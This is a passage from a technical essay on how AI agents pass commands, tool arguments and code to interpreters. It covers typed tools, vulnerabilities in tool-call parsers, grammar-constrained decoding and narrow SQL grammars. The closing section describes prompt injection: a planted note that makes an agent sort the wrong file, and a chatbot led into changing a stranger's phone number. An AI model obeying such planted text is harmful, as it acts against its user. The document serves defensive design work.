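If a temporary file holds the whole command, the backticks in the commit message are still active when Bash reads the file. If the file holds only the message and the agent runs `git commit -F message.txt`, Git reads the text from the file and Bash never parses it. But the message has to reach the file without passing through a shell command, so the model must pass it to the harness as a separate value.

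## Typed tool interfaces

A typed tool takes named arguments of fixed types. If one of them is for a commit message, the model can pass the message to the harness as a separate value. The harness can then start the program without a shell, so the message never becomes part of a command string and doesn't need quoting for Bash.

### One commit written two ways

Here is the commit about `build.yml` as a command string:

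```
git commit -m "Fix typo in `build.yml`"
```

The same action as a call to a tool named `git_commit` might look like this:

```
{"tool": "git_commit",
 "arguments": {"message": "Fix typo in `build.yml`"}}
```

The harness parses the JSON and starts Git with a list of arguments, where `message` is the value from the call:

`subprocess.run(["git", "commit", "-m", message])`

Git now records the whole message because no shell runs the text between the backticks as a command. The table shows which programs parse the text on each route.

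| Parser | Command string | Named argument |
|---|---|---|
| The harness, reading the tool call | in most systems | yes |
| The shell, splitting words and performing expansions | yes | no |
| Git, reading its options | yes | yes |
| Git, tidying the message | yes | yes |

The last two parsers can still cause small errors. Git removes spaces at the ends of lines by default, so some messages change slightly on either route. A tool that takes a file name should put `--` before it, in case the name begins with a dash. On Windows, as Rust's developers found, the argument list depends on a hidden escaping step.

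The typed call also restores the boundary between fixed and variable text, which is missing when a model writes a whole command. The fixed part is in the harness's code, where a programmer can review it once, and the model supplies only the message. If the message contains `date` in backticks, those characters are now always treated as text, so the shell doesn't run them as a command. This is less convenient for an agent that wants today's date in its message, because it has to get the date from another tool first.

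### Tools with a single command field

Many harnesses offer a tool whose only argument is called `command`. Such a tool is typed in form only. The JSON parser can confirm that the command is a string, but every shell command is a string, so the type rules nothing out. Bash still parses the value, and the model also has to escape the command's double quotation marks for JSON:

```
{"tool": "shell",
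 "arguments": {"command": "git commit -m \"Fix typo in `build.yml`\""}}
```

This commit loses its file name, as the original did. A `query` argument that holds SQL has the same weakness. Judging a typed interface requires checking whether another program will parse each argument as a language.

In the versions Li and colleagues inspected, Codex and LangChain use a command field in this way. OpenHands also takes a command string but starts the program without a shell. Backticks are therefore harmless there, but an unquoted `guest list.txt` still becomes two arguments.

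In their larger QuoteBench campaign, Li and colleagues compared direct replies with tool calls to test how well models write commands through a tool of this kind. The calls went through each developer's own shell tool, and the six models had three attempts at every effort setting. The first three columns of figures in the table come from runs on Linux. Differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Direct reply (%) | Shell tool (%) | Difference on Linux | Difference on macOS |
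|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.8 | 95.4 | 98.0 | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| Opus-5 | 98.2 | 97.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Fable-5 | 99.3 | 97.1 | −2.1 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9 | 94.3 | −2.5 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.8 | 95.0 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 95.7 | 85.7 | −10.0 | −4.0 |

On Linux, five of the six models did worse with the shell tool than with direct replies. On macOS, the totals were nearly equal, with 4,236 successes out of 4,368 for the tool and 4,230 for direct replies. The models wrote all the commands in macOS sessions, and the researchers later ran them on Linux, where some standard programs accept different options. The number of tool commands that stopped with an ordinary error code rose from 41 on macOS to 128 on Linux. Platform differences therefore probably explain more of the Linux gap than quoting does, although it is unclear why the direct replies were less affected.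 None of the differences was statistically reliable. The results provide no evidence that putting a command in a typed field makes it safer, as expected, since Bash parses the same string either way.

### The call is also text

A model writes a tool call as part of its text output, so a program has to find the call and extract its arguments. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers, describes how its parser does this for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. Special markers show where each call and each argument begins and ends, and every argument has a name and a type. Numbers, lists and records are written in JSON. Strings appear between their markers exactly as the model wrote them, without escaping.

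The format's documentation acknowledges that if a string contains the text of the closing marker, the parser can't distinguish it from the real end of the argument. An agent that tries to save a guide to the Kimi K3 format might therefore save only the part before the first example. The same thing happens when a script containing `EOF` goes through a heredoc that ends in `EOF`.

Kimi's markers are dedicated tokens, so the tokens in the model's raw output could in principle show whether a marker is real or just ordinary characters that spell the same text. But the parser runs after the output is converted to text, when both look the same. If a record is not valid JSON, the parser passes it to the tool as a plain string, whereas a recognizer built on LangSec principles would reject the call.

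Such parsers can fail more seriously. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) reports that one of vLLM's parsers detected tool calls with a very complex, nested regular expression. Such a pattern can match the same text in a huge number of ways, and the time needed to try them all may grow exponentially with the length of the text, so an attacker could stall the server. In Poll's terms this is a processing flaw, because the bug is in the parser itself.

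The second flaw, in the parser for the programming model Qwen3-Coder, became public in August 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) traces it to how the parser converted arguments to their types. When a tool's description gave an argument no type that the parser recognized, the parser passed the argument's value to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. A user who got the model to put code in such an argument could run it on the server. vLLM 0.10.1.1 fixed the flaw.

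That parser could have corrupted even harmless values. The interface was supposed to keep data away from interpreters, but its parser evaluated arguments with no recognized type as Python code. Python treats `2026-12-15` as a subtraction, so a date in such an argument could have reached the tool as the number 1999.

Von Hippel and Miyazono write that such flaws arise when developers extend these parsers bit by bit as customers ask for features, usually running them alongside the main application without isolation. A better parser would assume nothing about the model's output. If it could not parse a reply, it would return a clear error that the model could use to correct the call.

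Calls can also fail because of the text that goes into the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls. On vLLM it made only 218, for three reasons:

- vLLM left out the setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
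- Where an earlier message was empty, vLLM turned it into a list, and the list's brackets and quotation marks appeared in the prompt.
- The parser expected names such as `functions.search:2` and discarded valid calls when the model wrote `search:2`.

The first fault caused most of the losses, and the first two were both errors in constructing the prompt, which is itself a string built from a template. After repairs, successful calls rose to about 1,000, but 318 of 1,325 attempted calls still failed validation, some because the model called a tool that the request had not offered. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' servers. Moonshot now publishes tests that measure, among other things, the accuracy of tool calls.

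Most of these errors are less dangerous than a misquoted shell command, because a call the parser discards has no effect. The exception is the `eval` flaw, which occurred because a program ran an argument it should only have stored.

### Wrong payloads and changed structures

In a pilot, Li and colleagues also replaced the command string altogether with typed operations, using 18 unpublished tasks that suited them. Two models attempted each task. They passed 25 of 36 attempts with typed operations and 35 of 36 with Bash.

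The most common mistake in the eleven failures was to copy into the payload the special brackets that the instructions had put around it to mark its start and end. Most of the failures were not syntax errors, and ten of them left a wrong result without stopping the program. The pilot is small, and much of the difference comes from one repeated mistake that a clearer prompt might correct. Still, the pilot shows that a typed field cannot ensure that a model copies text accurately.

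A copying error in a typed tool call differs from a shell failure in what it can affect. Suppose a model has to save the text "costs $5" in a file and copies the surrounding brackets too. The tool writes to the right file but adds a few unwanted characters. When a shell misparses a payload, it may run a program or write to a different file, and only the agent's permissions limit the possible effects. With a typed tool, the effects are limited to what the tool can do with one wrong value.

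Wrong values are also easier to detect because the harness has the payload as a separate object. It can compare the payload with text the user supplied without working out which characters of a command were meant as data.

The protection is weaker when a single argument can do a lot of damage. A tool that deletes folders would empty a drive if the model passed the drive's root as the path, even if no parser misread anything. In the deletions reported by Cursor users, however, the agents had chosen the right folder, and the nested quotation marks changed the path. A typed tool would have avoided that. The model would still have to escape backslashes for JSON, but if it forgot to in `C:\notes`, the tool would look for a folder that almost certainly doesn't exist and report an error. The tool could also refuse to delete the root of any drive, which is simple to check when the path is a separate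 argument.

### Editing programs by name

Coding agents usually edit a file by giving a piece of existing text and its replacement. The model has to reproduce the old text exactly, and the edit fails if the spacing differs or the same text occurs twice. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this method with typed operations on a program's parse tree. The agent names a function or class, such as `file.py::ClassName::method`, and asks the tool to replace it, remove it or insert code after it. The tool locates the code, adjusts the indentation, parses the result and rejects any edit that would leave invalid syntax.

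Six models tried to fix 500 real bugs reported in Python projects, using either text editing or CODESTRUCT. With CODESTRUCT, four of the models raised the share of bugs they fixed by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points. GPT-5-nano improved most, from 19.6% to 40.4%, largely because the number of tasks it finished without changing any code fell from 233 to 36. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse, dropping from 13.2% to 13.0%. For the three strongest models, failed edits per task fell by 76% to 88%.

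Some of this improvement came from CODESTRUCT's reading tool, which lets an agent read a function by name instead of searching through the file. When Kim and colleagues removed this tool, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 5.2 points. Removing the typed editing tool lowered the score by only 1.4 points, although it raised costs by 38.7%.

The replacement code is still a string that the model writes, and the syntax check catches only code that Python would reject. A line indented one level too far is often valid, but it may run on every pass through a loop instead of once at the end. The tool also needs a file that already parses, so it can't repair one with a syntax error. Still, an agent that refers to a function by name works on something close to the intended structure and leaves much of the unparsing to a program that engineers can test.

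### Code and JSON inside other text

If a typed call uses JSON, any code in it must be escaped, including every line break. Early tests by Aider, a coding assistant, suggested that this escaping made models worse at programming. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* found that when the output format was complicated, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote worse code and followed the format less reliably.

Aider repeated the comparison in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports the average pass rates over five runs:

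| Model | Code in Markdown (%) | Code in JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8 | 57.6 |

The August version of GPT-4o scored slightly lower, at 56.9%, when a strict mode made it follow a set JSON structure. This suggests that malformed JSON was not the main problem for that model. All of these models are now obsolete, so we can't infer from these figures how much current models lose.

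Aider's results help explain why designers have tried formats without escaping. According to Lijin's *A new trick for generating code in JSON*, the developers of BAML, a tool for structured output, responded to those results by letting models put Markdown code blocks inside JSON. Ordinary JSON parsers would reject such a reply, so the output is a new language that needs its own parser. Kimi K3's unescaped strings involve a similar trade-off. The model can write a program naturally, but certain text can end the argument early.

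A later experiment seems at first to show that JSON itself is the problem. In Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz compared two versions of an invented command-line program that sets up online services. One took more than 30 values as flags, such as `--region us-east-1`, and the other took them in one JSON record. Five models ran the same task five times with each version.

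Every run with flags was correct. With JSON, the three strongest models were also always correct, but MAI-Code-1-Flash succeeded in three runs of five and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two. JSON also cost between four and eleven times as much, mainly because the agents had to retry. In its three failed runs, Haiku wrote correct JSON but could not pass it through PowerShell intact.

Mastykarz concludes that flags help because they limit what the model can write. That may be part of the explanation, but both versions passed through a shell, and the JSON contained dozens of quotation marks while the flag values were mostly plain words and numbers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the task in Bash, JSON cost 1.5 times as much as flags, compared with nine times in PowerShell, so the large difference came from quoting JSON for PowerShell. A harness that passed the record directly to the program would avoid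 this problem, and flags would have their own quoting problems if the values contained apostrophes or dollar signs. Poehnelt's *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* recommends JSON instead, which may work well where the shell handles it reliably.

### What schemas leave out

Developers disagree about whether agents should have typed tools at all. Gradient Flow's *What happens when your agent can touch money* describes a friendly debate between supporters of command-line programs and supporters of the Model Context Protocol, in which each tool has a defined schema. The best argument for the command line is that its programs combine. This command counts how often each error message occurs in a folder's log files:

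`grep -h ERROR *.log | sort | uniq -c`

Each `|` in the pipeline sends one program's output to the next without involving the model. With three separate typed tools, the model would have to read the search results, copy them into a call to the sorting tool, and then copy the sorted lines into a third call. For 2,000 error lines, that means writing out 4,000 lines, any of which might contain a copying mistake.

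A designer could add a special tool for this task, but 20 basic tools can form 8,000 three-step sequences, too many to give each its own tool. A more general tool could accept a list of programs, each with its own list of arguments, and safely connect them in a pipeline without a shell. But agents also need loops, conditions and variables, and a schema that included these would amount to a new programming language written in JSON.

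Agents can instead write programs in an existing language and call their tools from there. In 2024, a research design called CodeAct made code the agent's normal way of acting, and more developers adopted the approach in 2025 and 2026. AutoGen saves the model's code in a file and runs it, and the example in vLLM's description of Kimi K3 is a call to a Python tool. An agent might write this program to set aside log files with many errors:

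```
for name in list_files("logs"):
    if count_matches(name, "ERROR") > 100:
        move_file(name, "review")
```

If the folder holds 50 files and eight of them have more than 100 errors, separate typed calls would take 59 steps: one to list the files, 50 to count errors and eight to move files. The program needs one call. Python also passes each file name from one function to the next, so the model doesn't have to copy any of them, whereas it would have to write a file name 58 times in the separate calls.

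A shell loop would also take a single call, but the model would have to quote the file name variable, because Bash splits unquoted variables at spaces. Python never splits values this way. A model that writes Python can therefore combine steps in one call, as in a shell, while keeping values separate, as with typed arguments, provided that functions such as `move_file` do not build shell commands themselves.

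The number of failures per session is roughly *n* × *h* × *p*. This design lowers *n*, the number of strings the model writes for interpreters, and probably *h*, the share of those strings that contain awkward text. But each program is longer than a command, so *p*, the chance that something in it goes wrong, may rise. In the pilot by Li and colleagues, models did better with Bash than with typed operations, but this is only indirect evidence because they did not write Python.

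The program is also a string, and it usually reaches the harness in a single field called `code`. Python parses that field as a language, just as Bash parses a field called `command`, but Python catches some mistakes sooner. An unclosed quotation mark stops a Python program before its first line runs, while Bash can run earlier lines of a script before it reaches the error. Other mistakes can still pass unnoticed in Python, such as an unescaped backslash in a Windows path.

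A program written by an agent can also start a shell or paste a value into an SQL query, so the agent can make the same injection errors as a human programmer. Query parameters and argument lists would prevent most of these errors, but the agent has to choose to use them, and its temporary programs usually run before anyone reviews them.

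## Grammar-constrained decoding

A harness can also restrict a command or program while the model is writing it. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the output token by token and blocks any token that would make a valid result impossible. If the model finishes, the text is syntactically valid in the chosen language.

### Masking one token at a time

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampler then draws one of them. The constraint acts between these two steps. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the permitted tokens. If *x* is the output so far, *V* the vocabulary and *L* the language, they are

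{*v* in *V* : there is a string *y* such that *xvy* is in *L*}

A token passes if at least one continuation would still complete a valid string. Ordinary parsers cannot run this test. They check only whether a string is complete, so they would reject the first half of a correct program (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025, *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*).

The engine masks every token that the grammar forbids, which means setting its probability to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and the sampler draws from them.

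The next table simplifies an example from *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023). The output must be a number with at least one digit and at most one decimal point. The vocabulary has five tokens and a marker that ends the output. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | First step: model (%) | First step: masked (%) | After `.2`: model (%) | After `.2`: masked (%) |
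|---|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | 45 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| `.` | 5 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| `42` | 20 | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| `.2` | 15 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| `1` | 10 | 20 | 24 | 48 |
| end | 5 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

In the first step, the valid tokens have a total probability of 50%, so the engine doubles the probability of each. If the sampler draws `.2`, the number has its decimal point, so the engine masks both tokens that contain a decimal point. The output may now end because it contains a digit.

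For a regular language like this, the parser is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Four states are enough here, because the automaton only has to record whether the output has a digit yet and whether it has a decimal point. Willard and Louf compute the permitted tokens for every state in advance. The engine looks them up at each step, and the average time this takes does not grow with the size of the vocabulary.

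The idea is older than their paper. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, used an incremental parser to reject invalid tokens while a model wrote SQL. This raised models with passable results to among the best of their time on two text-to-SQL tests. PICARD saves time by checking only the model's most probable tokens, according to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022). The system also enforces a little more than syntax, because it rejects queries that name a table the database does not have.

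### Tokens, stacks and speed

A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. In an example from Willard and Louf, the Python text `def foo(): pass` arrives as `d`, `ef`, `f`, `oo(`, `):`, a space and `pass`. The token `oo(` finishes the function's name and opens a bracket. After `def f`, an ordinary parser would take `f` for the whole name. A constrained decoder has to let the next token either extend the name or end it.

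Nesting makes it harder to work out which tokens are valid. To match brackets at any depth, a parser needs a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records what is still open. The stack can grow without limit, so no finite table can cover every possible stack. For example, whether the token `))` is valid depends on how many brackets are open. A simple engine would therefore check every token in the vocabulary against the current stack at every step. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and Gemma 3 has about 262,000.

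Engines avoid most of this work in different ways. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* prepares a classifier in advance, which then gives the complete mask after one pass over the parser stack. It computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Preparing the classifier can take a long time for a complex grammar, but users can share the result. Mündler and colleagues let the sampler draw a token first and check only that token. With a small model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) argues that the amount of work also depends on how the grammar is written, and can differ greatly between two grammars for exactly the same language.

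Grammar-constrained decoding is harder for agents because each request may come with different tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for this case. The model writes freely until it produces a tag such as `<function=get_weather>`. The engine then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments and lifts the constraint when they are complete. XGrammar-2 prepares its grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for its predecessor, and its output speed stays within 6% of that of unconstrained decoding. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang include it.

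Constraints can save time because an engine can insert text without running the model where the grammar allows only one continuation. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the engine Guidance took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token with this method, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints.

Developers who use a commercial model usually cannot add masking themselves, because the provider returns finished tokens rather than the full set of probabilities. They depend on the constraints the provider supports. By early 2025, OpenAI and Google accepted JSON schemas, which describe the fields a record must have and their types. In August 2025, OpenAI began accepting a developer's own context-free grammar for a tool's input.

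All these engines are built for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in positions in any order, so their partial output has gaps. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes a way to check whether any sentence of the language fits the text around the gaps. Alata and Gimenez use much the same computation to find which strings fit the blank in a template.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

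Masking also changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may continue only with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: `00000` and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit binary strings. Restricting its distribution to the valid strings would give each one a probability of 1/17.

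With masking, the first digit is 0 half of the time, because both digits are still possible at that point. After a 0, the mask allows only more 0s, so the string `00000` has probability 1/2. Each of the other valid strings has probability 1/32.

A correct sampler would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then produce a valid string if it continued unconstrained. That chance is 1/16 after a first digit of 0, while a first digit of 1 always leads to a valid string. The weights are therefore 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask accounts only for whether this chance is zero.

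Grammar-constrained decoding can turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose a model is writing the query for O'Neill's phone number and has reached `surname = 'O`. It writes the correct doubled apostrophe 20% of the time and a single one 80% of the time. After a single apostrophe, it would continue with `Neill` 95% of the time, which is a syntax error, and end the query 5% of the time. The table shows the outcomes based on these invented figures.

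| Condition in the finished query | No constraint (%) | Masking (%) | Discard invalid queries and retry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `surname = 'O''Neill'`, correct | 20 | 20 | 83 |
| `surname = 'O'`, finds nobody | 4 | 80 | 17 |
| `surname = 'O'Neill'`, syntax error | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows the single apostrophe because a text value may end there. At the next step it blocks `Neill`, so the model can only end the query. Every query that would have been a syntax error becomes a valid search for someone called O. Discarding invalid queries and sampling again would preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid queries, but here it would take about four attempts on average. A real model might recover better, for example by adding the second apostrophe late, and a real agent would also learn from the database's error message.

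Park and colleagues analysed this distortion in 2024 and called the remedy grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, uses earlier samples to estimate which beginnings tend to lead to valid strings. *AdapTrack* (2025) goes back to revise earlier choices, which is what the O'Neill query needs. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion remains in servers that combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It also gives an exact correction for simple classes of language, such as regular languages.

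### Why valid syntax does not exclude injection

Even with a perfect sampler, a grammar constraint that admits all of SQL or all of Bash excludes no successful injections. An injection works only if the interpreter accepts the whole string, so every successful injection is a valid sentence of the target language.

The same holds for self-injection. A mask for Bash would have allowed the commit message that lost `build.yml` and the correct QuoteBench replies that the unescaped wrapper broke, because they were all part of valid Bash commands.

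Such a mask excludes only text that the interpreter would have rejected anyway. This is of some use, because it stops Bash from running part of a script before reaching a syntax error. But a rejection is also the kind of failure an agent is most likely to notice.

### Narrower languages

Protection has to come from a language smaller than the interpreter's own. For the library's phone numbers, the smallest useful one has a fixed template and a blank that admits no syntax:

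```
query = "SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = '" text "'"
text  = any number of: a character other than ' , or ''
```

The grammar allows an apostrophe in the blank only if it is doubled, so the text there cannot end the value early. The next table compares this grammar with two larger ones.

| What the model might write | All of SQL | Any single `SELECT` on `members` | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
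| `... surname = 'O'Neill'` | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| `DROP TABLE members` | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| `... surname = 'Smith' OR 1=1` | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| `... surname = 'ONeill'` | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `... surname = 'O''Neill'` | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Only the fixed template gives every permitted query the same structure. It still allows a wrong name, including the `'O'` that masking produced above, because a grammar doesn't encode whose number the user wanted.

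Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, built TeCoD, a system of this kind, to improve accuracy, not security. It turns past queries into templates whose blanks accept only a text value or a number. When a new question matches a template, the model can fill in only those blanks. On matching questions, accuracy was almost 90%, compared with about 60% when the prompt included similar examples.

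TeCoD's weakness is its matcher, which made the right decision about 91% of the time. A wrongly chosen template guarantees a wrong query. Jivani and colleagues estimate that more than half of the questions in a large bank's records would have had an earlier query of the same form. The others would need a freely written query.

Tokens that cross the boundary between a blank and the template also cause problems here. A model may be more likely to generate `1;` as one token, although the `1` belongs to the blank and the semicolon to the template. TeCoD therefore lets the model choose new tokens for the template text next to each blank, and uses a grammar to keep the text itself the same.

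This is close to the safe sublanguage that von Hippel and Miyazono want SQL tools to enforce. They suggest building on Willard and Louf's technique by extending it to richer languages and to output contracts with arbitrary conditions.

A parser with the same narrow grammar could also meet their demand by checking the finished query and rejecting it if it doesn't fit. This would give the same protection, and it would work with a commercial model whose provider doesn't support grammars. Masking avoids retries but distorts the model's output. If rejecting a query does little harm, checking afterwards seems better for security, because the harness can also log the rejected query.

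A narrow shell grammar could require the command to be `git commit -m '`, the message, and a closing `'`, with any apostrophe in the message written as `'\''`. The shell would then treat the backticks around `build.yml` as ordinary text. But the model would be writing only the message, which a typed tool can accept without a grammar. Grammars are more useful for requests whose structure varies, such as searches with different numbers of conditions on a few listed columns. A designer can write a grammar that permits only those searches, but each addition to it allows more strings whose effects someone has to consider.

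### Coverage, validity and correct values

Geng and colleagues tested constrained decoding on almost 10,000 JSON schemas from real software. For each engine, they counted how many schemas it accepted and for how many of those the output was valid. The open-source engines ran with a model with only one billion parameters, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Gemini. The table shows the results for schemas that describe function calls and for large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

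| Engine | Function calls: accepted (%) | Function calls: valid (%) | Large schemas: accepted (%) | Large schemas: valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no constraint | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | not reported |

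The constraint raised the success rate on function calls by only a few percentage points, even for this tiny model. On large schemas it tripled the success rate at best, and most outputs still failed, partly because some engines timed out. The commercial services accepted few of the large schemas, but their outputs matched the ones they did accept. Rejecting a schema they can't enforce is better for security, since a developer can respond to a refusal. All of these engines have changed since early 2025.

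Models now produce valid JSON more reliably than they fill it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 returned JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The best score for correct values was 83.0% on plain text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American", and Singh and colleagues' company has its own model in the ranking. Still, a gap this large cannot come from syntax, so a mask cannot close it.

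Programs show the same pattern. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, were syntax errors. The other 94% broke the language's type rules, so they built a decoder that also enforces those rules. Suppose `num` holds a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`, a call to a function that needs text. A syntax mask would let the model close the bracket. The type-aware decoder blocks the closing bracket but allows continuations such as `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

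A context-free grammar cannot express such rules in general, because they depend on what the program declared earlier. The decoder more than halved compilation errors in code written by models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The share of programs that worked rose less, by a relative 3.5% when the models wrote new code and 37% when they repaired code that did not compile. The median time per task rose by 39% on one set of tasks and by 52% on the other. Some programs were never finished, because after the decoder steered a model away from its first choice, the model kept adding one call after another until it ran out of tokens.

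### The dispute about reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason worse when they must answer in a format such as JSON. Will Kurt, of the company behind Outlines, replied that the experiments had used poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They are partly arguing about different things, because asking for JSON in the prompt is different from enforcing it with a mask on the output.

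Geng and colleagues tested the effect of masking alone. They ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with and without constraints, using Kurt's prompts and a schema that put a reasoning field before the answer field. With the Guidance engine, the model's scores rose from 50.7% to 54.0% on joining the last letters of names, from 52.6% to 55.9% on tracking swapped objects, and from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics. With the other three engines, the gains ranged from 0 to 3.6 points. These are small differences on one old model, and the project that develops Guidance also publishes the benchmark. Still, the results count against the claim that masking must harm reasoning.

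The distortion does, however, give a reason to expect some harm. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write `89,000` but might write `890000` because the grammar allows only digits. More recently, Li and colleagues combined the server SGLang with llguidance, another engine from the Guidance project, and found that one small model returned empty outputs and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model drifted from English into other languages. They were testing llguidance as a competitor to XGrammar-2, and the fault may lie in how SGLang and llguidance fitted together.

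Much of the dispute may not matter for agents, because an engine that constrains only the arguments of a tool call leaves the model free to reason before the call. The risk is greater when a constrained field holds a long program, because the model makes many of its decisions as it writes the program.

### When the grammar and the interpreter disagree

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output matches the engine's grammar, but the output's effects depend on the parser that reads it. Any difference between the grammar and the parser is a parser differential. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid records and under-constrained if it permits invalid ones. They ran four engines on the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 features. XGrammar permitted invalid records for 38 of the features, Outlines for eight, llama.cpp for seven and Guidance for one.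 XGrammar also had the fewest outright failures to process a schema, so its developers apparently traded strictness for coverage.

An accurate grammar for one database can be wrong for another. The phone-number grammar treats a backslash as an ordinary character, which suits PostgreSQL's default settings but not MySQL's. If a grammar used the same rule for text, a query for a Windows folder could end in `folder = 'C:\notes\'`. MySQL would read the final `\'` as part of the value and not find where the text ends. A small slip can also make a grammar wrong. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* prints its rule for text values in two forms, one with a misplaced bracket. Read literally, that version forbids every apostrophe, so a query could not search for a name like O'Neill.

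Bash is harder because no context-free grammar captures all of it. The writer of a heredoc chooses the word that ends it, and a parser has to recognize the same word after any amount of text. Context-free grammars cannot require two arbitrary words to be equal. Aliases, which are user-defined abbreviations, can also change how Bash parses a line, so the right grammar depends on what the session has already run.

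A designer can leave these features out and allow, for example, only heredocs that end in `EOF`. That grammar would be workable, but it would still accept the installation script that contains its own `EOF`, because the lines after that `EOF` are valid commands.

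## Prompt injection: correct structure, wrong purpose

Escaping, typed tools and grammars help an interpreter parse an agent's output as intended. Even when they work perfectly, the agent can do something its user never asked for. One cause is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, makes it follow someone else's instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort `guest list.txt`, and a colleague has left a note in the same folder asking readers to sort the seating plan instead. An agent that obeys the note has the wrong purpose, however well it quotes the file name. Purpose and quoting can fail separately, so there are four cases:

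| | The agent meant what its user wanted | The agent meant something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The shell parses the command as the agent meant** | `sort 'guest list.txt'` sorts the guest list | `sort 'seating plan.txt'` sorts the wrong file |
| **The shell parses it differently** | `sort guest list.txt` looks for two files, `guest` and `list.txt` | `sort seating plan.txt` looks for two files, neither of them wanted |

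The right-hand column covers more than prompt injection, because an agent could also choose the seating plan because it misread the request. Von Hippel and Miyazono divide security risks by cause into accidental, malicious and "architectural" ones, where architectural risks are mismatches between a system's goals and its security. An accident can produce any of the three faulty cases in the table, so an investigator who knows that nobody attacked the agent still can't tell which repair to make.

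Repairing string construction corrects a command's structure but not its purpose. If the agent has chosen the wrong file, passing `seating plan.txt` as a separate typed argument gets the name to `sort` intact, which makes the agent more likely to sort the wrong file. Pedro and colleagues got a chatbot to change a stranger's phone number, and the SQL it wrote had no errors.

A very narrow interface is a partial exception. A tool that can sort only the guest list cannot sort the seating plan, whatever instructions the colleague's note contains. But this restriction works by removing the agent's choice, and most agents are useful because they can choose what to do.

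### One stream of tokens

Prompts have no equivalent of a parameterised query. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for a language model as

*F*(*p* || *d*)

where *F* is the model, *p* the developer's prompt, *d* the outside data, and || means joining two strings. This is a template with a blank at the end, which the developer fills by pasting. In SQL, a grammar determines where the value in the blank stops. English has no rule by which a parser could tell that a sentence belongs to *d* and is therefore not an instruction.

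Developers mark the boundary by giving a chat model its input as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool", which a library joins with special tokens. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, assume that a well-written library lets no message break out of its role. If so, the list passes a kind of round-trip test, because a program could recover from the tokens exactly which characters came from a web page.

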